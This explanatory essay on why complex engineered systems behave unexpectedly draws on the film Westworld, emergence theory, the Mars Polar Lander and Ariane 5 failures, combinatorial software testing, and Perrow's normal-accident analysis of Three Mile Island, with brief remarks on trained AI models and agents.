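# Why complex engineered systems behave in ways their designers did not foresee, and what this means for AI

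## What the Westworld problem is

The Westworld problem arises when people build or run a system whose overall behaviour they cannot explain or predict. The name comes from *Westworld*, a 1973 science fiction film that Michael Crichton wrote and directed, and does not refer to an established theory. Engineers face the problem with power grids, aircraft and software, as do people who train AI systems. Designers want a system to stay within a range of behaviour and operating conditions, called its intended parameters. The puzzle is how the system can leave that range when its designers understood its parts.

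### The film

The story takes place at Delos, a resort where guests pay $1,000 a day to live among humanlike robots in copies of the American West, medieval Europe and ancient Rome. Technicians run the resort from an underground control room and repair damaged robots overnight. Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*, a transcript of the film, includes a supervisor's report on the breakdowns at a meeting with his colleagues. After the resort opened, the robots had 0.3 malfunctions per 24 hours of activation, which matched the computer predictions, and most were minor. Six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World began to rise, and it doubled within a week. A growing share of the faults were in the robots' central units. The staff found and corrected a humidity control problem, but the rate kept climbing, and then the other two worlds began to have trouble.

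The supervisor compares the pattern to an infectious disease that spreads from one area to the next. His colleagues answer that there are many ways to order such data and that they find it hard to believe in a disease of machinery. He replies that the robots are almost as complicated as living organisms, that other computers designed some of them, and that "we don't know exactly how they work."

Delos does have safeguards. The guests' revolvers carry a heat sensor and will not fire at anything with a high body temperature, so a guest who mistakes another guest for a robot cannot shoot him. In engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions outside the system. The sensor deals with one hazard, an armed guest who cannot tell people from machines, which leads to a loss if somebody walks into the line of fire. It does not protect guests from swords,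 and Bigliardi (2019), in *We Don't Know Exactly How They Work*, a study of the film and its critics, notes that Crichton never explains what protects them from blades, ricochets or brawls.

The malfunctions begin to affect guests gradually. A robot rattlesnake bites a man, although its program forbids it to strike, and the technicians find no mechanical damage or tampering. The supervisor wants to close the resort for a month. The others think that rash, so they compromise. Delos will announce that it is overbooked and admit nobody new, but the guests already there will stay. Then a robot servant rejects a guest's advances, and again nobody can find a fault. A staff member explains that the directors feel closing now would hurt tourist confidence. Meanwhile, the repair crew takes the opportunity to give the Gunslinger, a robot that guests challenge and shoot, new infrared vision and sharper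 hearing.

The next morning a robot knight kills a guest. The controllers order a shutdown, but the robots do not respond. The controllers then cut the robots' power and the main grid, but the robots keep running on stored charge, which will last an hour in some and twelve in others. The relays have frozen, so nobody can restore the grid, which powers the control room's doors and ventilation. Because of the power cut, the controllers suffocate in their sealed room while the robots above them kill the guests.

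The critics Bigliardi reviews disagree about where the fault lies. Daniel Dinello reads the film as a warning about uncontrollable software errors in a vast system, and about technology that its own creators no longer understand. Kevin LaGrandeur blames careless oversight, because Delos put the robots to work without thoroughly checking them for flaws or installing adequate failsafe devices. Bigliardi himself blames overconfidence, both in people's ability to build failure-proof technology and in the technology itself. He adapts the old idea of hubris, without the gods or the arrogance, to mean a mismatch between what people think they can do and what they can do. It can arise simply because people wrongly believe they understand enough. He does not conclude that Delos should never have built the robots.

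According to Reactor's review *Westworld* (2026), the operators keep the park open more for commercial reasons, because closing it would bring bad press and lost revenue. The dialogue supports both readings, with disbelief at the first meeting and commercial worry after the second. Crichton's own view is closer to Bigliardi's reading. In Compute!'s interview *Michael Crichton*, he said that everyone remembers the robot running amok, but that he thought the film was as much about the decision whether to shut down the resort. He added that the characters just did not think the disaster was really going to happen.

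The film is useful because the people in the control room are ignorant in several ways at once, and in real cases each kind of ignorance needs separate treatment. It provides no evidence about real machines. Crichton never reveals what caused the malfunction, and he wrote that his aim was entertainment.

### Three kinds of ignorance

When the supervisor admits that nobody knows exactly how the robots work, he means that nobody fully understands the parts. Computers designed some of the machines, so the engineers at Delos may never have known the reasoning behind their design. When the snake's logic circuits fail, the staff can report only that they failed. They needed a way to find out what the circuits do, which a longer meeting would not have given them.

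The deaths in the control room have a different cause. Somebody there knows that the robots hold a charge, because he can say at once how long it will last. The controllers also know that the doors are electric. But nobody seems to have worked out beforehand what those two facts together mean for an order to cut the power. People understand each part well enough but not how the parts interact, and rehearsing the shutdown with the resort empty could have exposed this gap.

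The decision to stay open is a failure to act on a known danger. After the snake bite the managers stop admitting new guests, which makes little sense unless they think the resort may be unsafe, but they let the current guests stay. A complete circuit diagram might not have helped, because Delos had no one with both the authority to close the resort and the willingness to risk a false alarm. The line between failing to act on a danger and failing to foresee it is blurred, since people can half-believe a warning, but the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Better diagnosis does little for an organisation that is unwilling to shut down, and even a cautious organisation can run into an interaction that nobody thought to look for.

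### Weak and strong emergence

Ignorance of interactions is the most puzzling of these failings. Full knowledge of a system's parts and their arrangement is often not enough to predict its behaviour, even though the system consists of nothing else. The reason is emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and is not visible in any part alone. Waves of congestion on a road are one of the examples that Nwafor offers to engineering teachers in *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems*. A system's weight is not emergent because, as Axelsson (2022) points out in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, it is just the sum of the weights of the parts, whatever their arrangement.

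Emergent behaviour can be what the designers wanted, as when an aeroplane flies although none of its components can fly alone. It can also be something no one designed. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, borrows the example of an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 is not part of the design. Surprise is a poor test of emergence because it depends on the observer. Axelsson notes that a phenomenon may surprise people the first time but not the second, and that once someone has described it, others can anticipate it without having seen it.

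The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the most useful definition of emergence for engineers in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system of small parts, a rule that determines how the states of those parts change from one moment to the next, and the external conditions, which include the starting state. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. No formula gives a later state directly, and the work grows roughly in proportion to how far into the future one wants to look.

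His example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise it dies. Anyone can work out the whole future of some starting patterns on paper. But as far as anyone knows, the only way to learn whether the R pentomino, a pattern of only five connected cells, will grow for ever is to let it run. It spreads, scatters debris and throws off small clusters that travel across the grid, then settles down after 1,103 steps.

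Bedau argues that even a calculator with superhuman powers would still have to simulate, though it would do so much faster than people. A harder limit follows from Conway's proof that patterns in the Game of Life can form a universal computer. Combined with a classic result in computing theory, the proof implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible starting pattern, whether the grid will ever stabilise. So a person can know a very simple rule completely and still have no general method for foreseeing its results.

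One can still run many random starting patterns, measure how often the travelling clusters appear, and state the result as a probability without deriving it from the rule. The rate of 0.3 malfunctions a day at Delos is roughly this type of figure. It describes a regularity of the system as a whole, and the staff could use it to predict how many malfunctions to expect while conditions stayed the same, but not to work out what had changed when the rate began to climb.

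Philosophers have disputed details of the definition. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need for simulation is not enough for emergence, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the full record can capture them. This added condition matters less to engineers than to theorists of emergence, because a failure with no pattern can do just as much harm as one with a pattern.

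Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computation would not be enough to deduce them, so new fundamental laws would have to connect the two levels. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving research programme that uses it.

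Engineers do not need to settle that dispute, because explaining a blackout or a crashed program does not require a new law of nature. Such failures are hard to predict because predicting them takes a lot of computation and people do not fully know the starting conditions. Both obstacles belong to weak emergence, where Nwafor also places most emergent behaviour in engineering. Axelsson adds that engineers may still have to treat a phenomenon as though it were strongly emergent, and study it only at the level of the whole system, if a simulation would take longer than the project has or if nobody can measure the state of all the parts at once. Some engineers use the terms differently. Holt (2024), a technical fellow at Boeing, uses "weak emergence" for what a team can confidently design into an aeroplane and "strong emergence" for what analysis cannot predict in advance. Much of what he would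 call strong is weak in Bedau's sense.

### Accidents, programs and trained models

Accident researchers distinguish system accidents from component failure accidents. A system accident, which the sociologist Charles Perrow also called a normal accident, happens when several failures interact in a way no one foresaw, though people could have handled each one alone. The suffocation at Delos is a fictional example, caused by a combination of robots that ignore commands, relays that freeze and doors that need power. In a component failure accident, one part fails, with consequences that designers could expect. An example is a robot falling over because its balance mechanism has broken, as apparently happens in the film.

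The supervisor's complaint about the parts themselves applies again to AI. Engineers write the rules of a conventional program, and when it misbehaves they can in principle find the lines responsible. A trained model is an AI system whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted automatically on data. Its engineers choose the general structure, the data and the adjustment procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and a person reading the numbers will not find those rules spelled out. Chalmers drew this contrast in a note from 1990 that he attached to his later paper. He wrote that programmers using COBOL, a language for business software, get out only what they put in, whereas the designers of a neural network work only at a low level and hope that complex abilities will emerge. The contrast is a little too neat, because conventional software can also do things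 that nobody planned, as his own operating system shows. Still, programmers who investigate the overload at 35 users have readable parts to start from.

An AI agent is a trained model that takes a series of actions through software tools to pursue a task. It might search a database, edit a file and then run the program it has just changed. Engineers may know what each tool does and still fail to foresee the sequence of actions, because each result affects what the agent does next. Nobody can fully interpret the model, and the system can also produce interactions that nobody has tested. The problem of untested interactions grows when several agents act on one another's output.

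## How parts that work as designed combine into unforeseen behaviour

The number of ways parts can affect one another grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If each part is either on or off, the system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion states every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

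Suppose a system has 100 parts, each either on or off. Engineers test it with everything off, then with each part on by itself, and then with each pair on. They find that every part works and that every pair works together. These tests cover 5,051 states but leave out every state with three or more parts on, which is almost all of the possible states. Most of the untested states may be harmless, but tests of parts and pairs do not show which ones are dangerous.

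A fault can go unnoticed in the same way in a few lines of code. Kuhn (2012), a computer scientist at the US standards agency NIST, gave the example of a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty line sat inside two nested conditions, so the program reached it only when both were true. Tests that met only one condition at a time would never run that line, even if they continued for years.

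### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting just before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, but was never heard from again. Because it sent no data during the descent, investigators had to work from designs, documents and tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which had managed the mission for NASA, appointed the JPL Special Review Board. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board traced the probable cause to software that shut down the engines too early.

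Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software cut them as soon as any sensor signalled contact. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor give a false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two "on" readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two "on" readings, and many of the false signals in tests lasted that long.

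The software kept the false touchdown reading after the signal had ended. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it began to act on the sensor data. It first checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that still read "on". The sensor no longer did, so it passed as healthy, but the stored value still indicated a touchdown and the engines stopped. Casani (2000), who had chaired the board, said in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

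The mechanical engineers had seen the false signal in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997, but nobody recognised its importance. The systems engineers, who wrote the requirements for the whole spacecraft, had ruled that the software must not use the sensor data until the last 12 metres of the descent, a figure they later changed to 40. They intended this rule to guard against false signals, but it did not mention them. The programmers never received the rule, because whoever turned the system requirements into software requirements left it out. They did receive an instruction to start reading the sensors well before landing, which kept the computer's workload steady. On 30 June, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

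Each group could therefore assume that it did not have to deal with false signals. The JPL Special Review Board suggested that a systems engineer who heard about the leg test may have thought the altitude rule had already solved the problem. The mechanical engineers may not have known how the software stored a reading.

The project had several chances to find the mistake. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but an error in a wiring drawing blocked the sensor signals. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors registered contact, but they did not unfold the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor that was stuck on. The software correctly ignored that sensor, which gave the engineers some confidence in it. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, a team of more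 than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the landing could fail, but was satisfied by the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing.

The evidence for this explanation is strong but indirect. The investigators twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines. Casani called the evidence compelling but pointed out that no flight data confirmed the explanation, so other causes remained possible.

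### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Investigators had flight data and recovered both guidance units from the debris. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded beyond reasonable doubt that the rocket had lost its guidance because of software from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the guidance instruments before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it anyway, and the board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

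The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The unit's computer reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. Its backup, which ran identical software, had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

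The designers of the guidance software knew that such conversions could fail, and they had protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, reasoning that each either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. For horizontal velocity, this was true on Ariane 4. The source code did not explain the reasoning, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding it.

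Other people on the project knew Ariane 5's planned flight path. But the partners had agreed to leave it out of the guidance unit's requirements, and the board found no evidence that anybody had used it to check the unprotected variables. The supplier tested the unit thoroughly, but not on that flight path. A separate team simulated complete flights, but from 1992 it planned to use a software model instead of the real guidance units, partly because it regarded the units as already fully qualified. These decisions all rested on the assumption that a unit proven on Ariane 4 was ready for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

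### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats both losses as failures of safety rather than reliability. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* defines reliability as the probability that a part will behave as its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. An engineer can estimate this for a single valve. But safety is an emergent property of the whole system. The same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another, so nobody can determine whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to.

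Her clearest example is an accident at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve.

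More reliable parts would not have prevented this accident, because the computer followed its instructions exactly. They would not have saved Ariane 5 either, because a perfectly reliable guidance computer would still have shut down. Leveson has developed a method of hazard analysis from this distinction. She also uses the term "system accident" more broadly than the earlier definition, to include accidents in which nothing failed.

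Whether a part worked as designed can depend on which document one checks it against. Leveson writes that the components in both space losses met their specified requirements, while Casani told Congress that the lander's software was "not properly implemented". Both descriptions are fair, because the touchdown code broke the systems engineers' rule about early sensor data but met the software requirements, which omitted that rule.

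In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five accidents and found that in most cases the parts had met their specifications. However, plain mistakes also played a part. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after a ground software file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones, and a Milstar military satellite ended up in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant. Knowledge was divided in the Milstar case too, because several people carried out parts of the process that produced such constants, and each fully understood only their own part.

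Telephone engineers call one common form of this problem feature interaction. Suppose Ann blocks all calls from her phone to Carl's number, and Bob forwards his calls to Carl. When Ann rings Bob, she may reach Carl. Both features work, since Ann never dialled Carl's number and Bob's calls are forwarded as he asked. Nobody has decided whether the block should apply to the number a caller dials or to the person who answers.

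Two features can also compete for the same event. Call waiting tells a person who is already on the phone that someone else is calling, while another common feature forwards calls when the line is busy. If someone has both, the software needs a rule about which one acts first. The rule is usually easy to write once somebody has noticed the conflict. But adding one feature to a system with 100 creates 100 new pairs to consider, and different teams, sometimes in different companies, may have written the features.

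### Why engineers can understand most systems

Real systems seldom fit the assumption behind the counts at the start of this section, that every part is equally likely to affect every other part. The American social scientist Herbert Simon explained why this matters in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a paper that helped found the study of complexity. According to the blog post *Complex systems* (2011), he defined a complex system as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". But he argued that the complex systems we can make sense of are mostly nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of modules whose parts affect one another much more strongly and quickly than they affect parts elsewhere.

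His example, which Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises, is heat in an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Heat passes easily between cubicles in the same room but slowly between rooms. One can therefore study each room almost on its own in the short run, although the rooms affect one another in the long run. Because they do so only through their overall temperature, there is no need to track the heat passing between every pair of cubicles.

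Dividing a system into modules leaves engineers much less to check. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts. If engineers divide it into ten modules of ten parts, each module contains 45 pairs, or 450 in all, and there are another 45 pairs of modules. Engineers then have 495 relationships to examine instead of 4,950, provided the modules affect one another only in simple, well-understood ways. If each part is either on or off, a module has 1,024 states, which a computer can check in an instant.

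Modules also let separate teams work on one machine, but the two space losses show a limit of this approach. Both spacecraft were highly modular. The landing legs and the touchdown software interacted little, but the legs could change one stored value, and that value could stop the engines. A rare, narrow connection can still have a large effect, and teams may give it the least attention because they concentrate on their own modules, where most of the interactions are.

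In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), H. A. Simon warned that any complex systems that lack a hierarchy of modules may largely escape our observation and understanding, because tracing all the interactions of their parts would take more memory and computation than we have.

### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

There is also direct evidence that most software failures require only a few conditions to coincide. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with results from earlier studies. In all the software for which they had full counts,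 no failure needed more than six conditions.

Testing every pair of settings catches most of the flaws in some systems but misses many in others. Among recalled medical devices, such tests could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. For early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. On NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found over 80% of certain bugs in the planning software but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces.

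These figures probably make software look somewhat simpler than it is. The medical study covered 342 recalls, but only 109 of the reports had enough detail to count the conditions, and failures with complicated causes may be harder to describe. A failure that needs ten conditions may also happen so rarely that nobody reports it. But Kuhn and colleagues made cautious assumptions when browser and server reports were unclear, which may have made some counts too high. NIST calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

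If most failures each depend on only a few conditions, testers need far fewer tests than the total number of states suggests, because a single test covers many small combinations at once. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, but the six tests below cover every pair of settings in all four ways: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. A 1 means the setting is on.

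| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is off in test 1, which covers the "both off" case for all pairs. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Two groups of three out of five must overlap, so any two settings are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each setting in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests are enough for ten settings and no more.

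The same six tests miss many combinations of three settings. Settings A and B are on together only in tests 2 and 3, and C is on in both, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only when A and B are on and C is off. Any three settings have eight combinations, so six tests must miss at least two. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing* gives a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of three among ten such settings, and reports that testing at this level found roughly 90% of the bugs in four studies.

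Larger systems need more tests, but the reduction compared with testing every combination is also greater. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs and 10,000 ways to set each group of four, so about 48 million four-way combinations need testing. Each test covers 4,845 of them, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no two tests covered the same combination. Some overlap is unavoidable, so the estimate rises to about 20,000 tests, which automated tools can manage.

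NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. Testers also have to identify inputs and values before they can combine them, as an interviewee in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Conversations* notes. For example, Kuhn and colleagues class the Ariane 5 failure as one with a single condition, a higher horizontal velocity than that of earlier rockets. Testers who tried every combination of values from Ariane 4 flights would still have missed it.

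Quantities such as velocity also have too many possible values to test one by one. Testers divide the values into ranges and try one from each, assuming the program treats all values in a range alike. If a range runs from normal Ariane 4 velocities to well beyond them, a test with a low value will pass, but a higher value in the same range may still crash the computer.

The order and timing of events also cause trouble. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. In the Mars lander, it mattered whether a touchdown signal came before the software began to act on the data, whether it had ended by then, and, for signals lasting between 10 and 20 milliseconds, its exact timing relative to the sensor readings. The engineers had tested a sensor that stayed on, but not one that came on early and went off again. Engineers discovered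 the fault only after the loss, when one of them pressed the touchdown button too soon by mistake during a test on the 2001 lander. He let go at once, but to his surprise the software later shut the engines down too early.

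## Normal accidents and the dispute over whether they are inevitable

Engineers had more than two years to notice the fault in Mars Polar Lander's software, but the operators of a power station or chemical plant may have only minutes to work out how several faults have combined. Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents around this problem after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually, however hard people try to prevent them. Safety engineers accept much of his diagnosis but dispute the claim that such accidents are inevitable.

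### Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water that circulated through its core under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where its heat boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the resulting steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with steam above it, kept the reactor's pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened.

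According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the trouble probably began with a faulty check valve that let water into the equipment for purifying the feedwater. The staff had noticed this fault before and failed to fix it. The feedwater pumps and the turbine stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators, because someone had closed two valves for a routine test and nobody had reopened them. Without feedwater, the generators could boil dry in two or three minutes.

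The water in the reactor grew hotter and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should, and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor core keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still needs cooling. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

The valve had failed once before at this reactor, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open. The plant then installed an indicator, but it showed only whether the controls had signaled the valve to open or close. During the accident, it indicated that the valve was closed. Operators could also check the valve's drain pipe for signs of escaping water, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so those readings were unreliable.

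Emergency pumps began to force water into the reactor. The operators now had conflicting readings, with low pressure in the core but a high and still rising level in the pressuriser. Steam forming in the core made the instrument readings misleading, and no instrument measured the core's water level directly. The operators feared that the pressuriser would fill completely, which could seriously damage the plant, so they cut the emergency flow to about half.

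The operators did this because their training had taught them not to let the pressuriser fill up. The training department of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, said it also taught operators not to cut the flow when a reactor was losing coolant, but that instruction could help only people who knew coolant was escaping. At Three Mile Island, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. They dismissed a sudden peak in pressure as a probable instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty.

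More than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that the whole core could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. He counted four failures, which correspond to the loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. The first three had happened before, and he thought the operators would have easily handled any of the four if it had occurred alone.

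The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the operators' inappropriate actions were its major cause. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's regulator, blamed the design of the equipment, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow defended the operators, arguing that they had to decide about the flow of emergency water before anyone could know which decision was right. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the emergency water running. A few months later, another plant followed the new instructions and they proved dangerous, so experts revised them to be closer to the old ones.

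### Whether anyone could have foreseen the accident

Perrow described accidents of this kind as unforeseeable, but in his own account two engineers largely foresaw this one. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The operators there also cut the emergency flow when they saw the pressuriser filling. The plant was running at only about 9% of its capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged.

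Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. He wrote a memo recommending that the company warn every plant with this equipment against cutting the flow too early. His superiors took up the memo and sent it to the customer service division, where it stalled for months, partly because some experts feared that the advice would lead operators to overfill the pressuriser. An engineer asked the responsible manager about it at a water cooler. The manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer could not tell whether he meant no problem with overfilling the pressuriser or with uncovering the core. The warning went out 19 months after Kelley's memo, when the core at Three Mile Island had already melted.

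The other engineer, Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had no accident to study. His report described the misleading rise in the pressuriser's water level and how operators would probably respond. It reached the regulator in November 1977 and the manufacturer the following April. The manufacturer replied nine months later that it had considered these matters.

Perrow answers that warnings are easy to pick out only after an accident. American utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox said he had given the memo a low priority because new safety standards also needed his attention. This explains why the warnings got lost, but the accident was still foreseeable, because two people who studied the reactor saw the danger and the industry failed to get their knowledge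 to the control room. A better way of sorting warnings would remedy that failure, but it would not help with an interaction that no one has imagined, because nobody could have warned of it.

### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow generalised from Three Mile Island and classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways, and tight coupling means that the system lacks slack, delay or substitutes, so trouble in one part quickly reaches others. He contrasted complex systems with linear ones, whose parts affect one another in an expected sequence.

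*Accidents, Normal* lists eight features of complex systems. Parts sit close together, and one part may serve several others, so its failure affects them all. Subsystems connect with one another, and replacements are hard to find. Feedback loops carry the effects of a change back to where it began. Controls affect one another, operators rely on indirect information, and people only partly understand the process. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has several of these features. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

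In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. The system has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only backups and substitutes are those the designers provided, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes. In other manufacturers' designs this took 15 or 30 minutes, which would have given operators much longer to find the two closed valves.

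Perrow charted systems by the two properties and thought that each property called for a different kind of organisation. The table below gives an example from each quarter of his chart and the kind of control it needs. It follows the account of his argument in *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
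|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: central control | Nuclear plant: central and local control at once |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line: either central or local control | University: local control |

A dam is tightly coupled because a failure in one part quickly damages others, but people can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions but can absorb them. Someone else can take an absent teacher's class, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision.

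A nuclear plant combines the difficulties of both. Trouble spreads so fast that operators need drilled, coordinated responses, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But unexpected combinations of small failures make sense only to those who work closest to the equipment, so they need freedom to depart from the drill. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. The changing instructions about emergency water show the difficulty. Engineers at the centre could write a rule for a reactor losing coolant or for one in danger of overfilling, but the operators had to know which kind of accident they faced before applying it.

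There are ways to soften the dilemma. Researchers on high-reliability organisations, which have unusually good safety records despite dangerous work, argue that shared training and culture can coordinate people without constant orders. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives a more limited explanation of one of these researchers' favourite cases, in which even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing. The sailor does not need to understand the whole situation, because an aborted landing is almost always safe when there is little other traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

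Local authority therefore works best when the person on the spot has a safe action available. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know of one. They believed more water might overfill the pressuriser and damage the plant, but reducing the flow uncovered the core.

### What "normal" means

Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, though they may be very rare. In *Accidents, Normal* he starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Some failures will therefore happen, and in a complex, tightly coupled system they will occasionally combine into a system accident. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, in RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, objects to one point of Perrow's wording because complexity and coupling alone do not produce an accident.

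An accident that is inevitable given unlimited time can still be unlikely over a given period. In 1981 Perrow expected the American nuclear industry to accumulate about 400 reactor-years of operation over the next five years. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of at least one accident in 400 reactor-years is then 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, and in 4,000 reactor-years it is about 98%. If engineers reduce the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, the chance over 4,000 reactor-years falls to about 4%. An accident is eventually certain in both cases, as long as the yearly risk never falls further, but a government choosing between the two designs would care a great deal about the difference.

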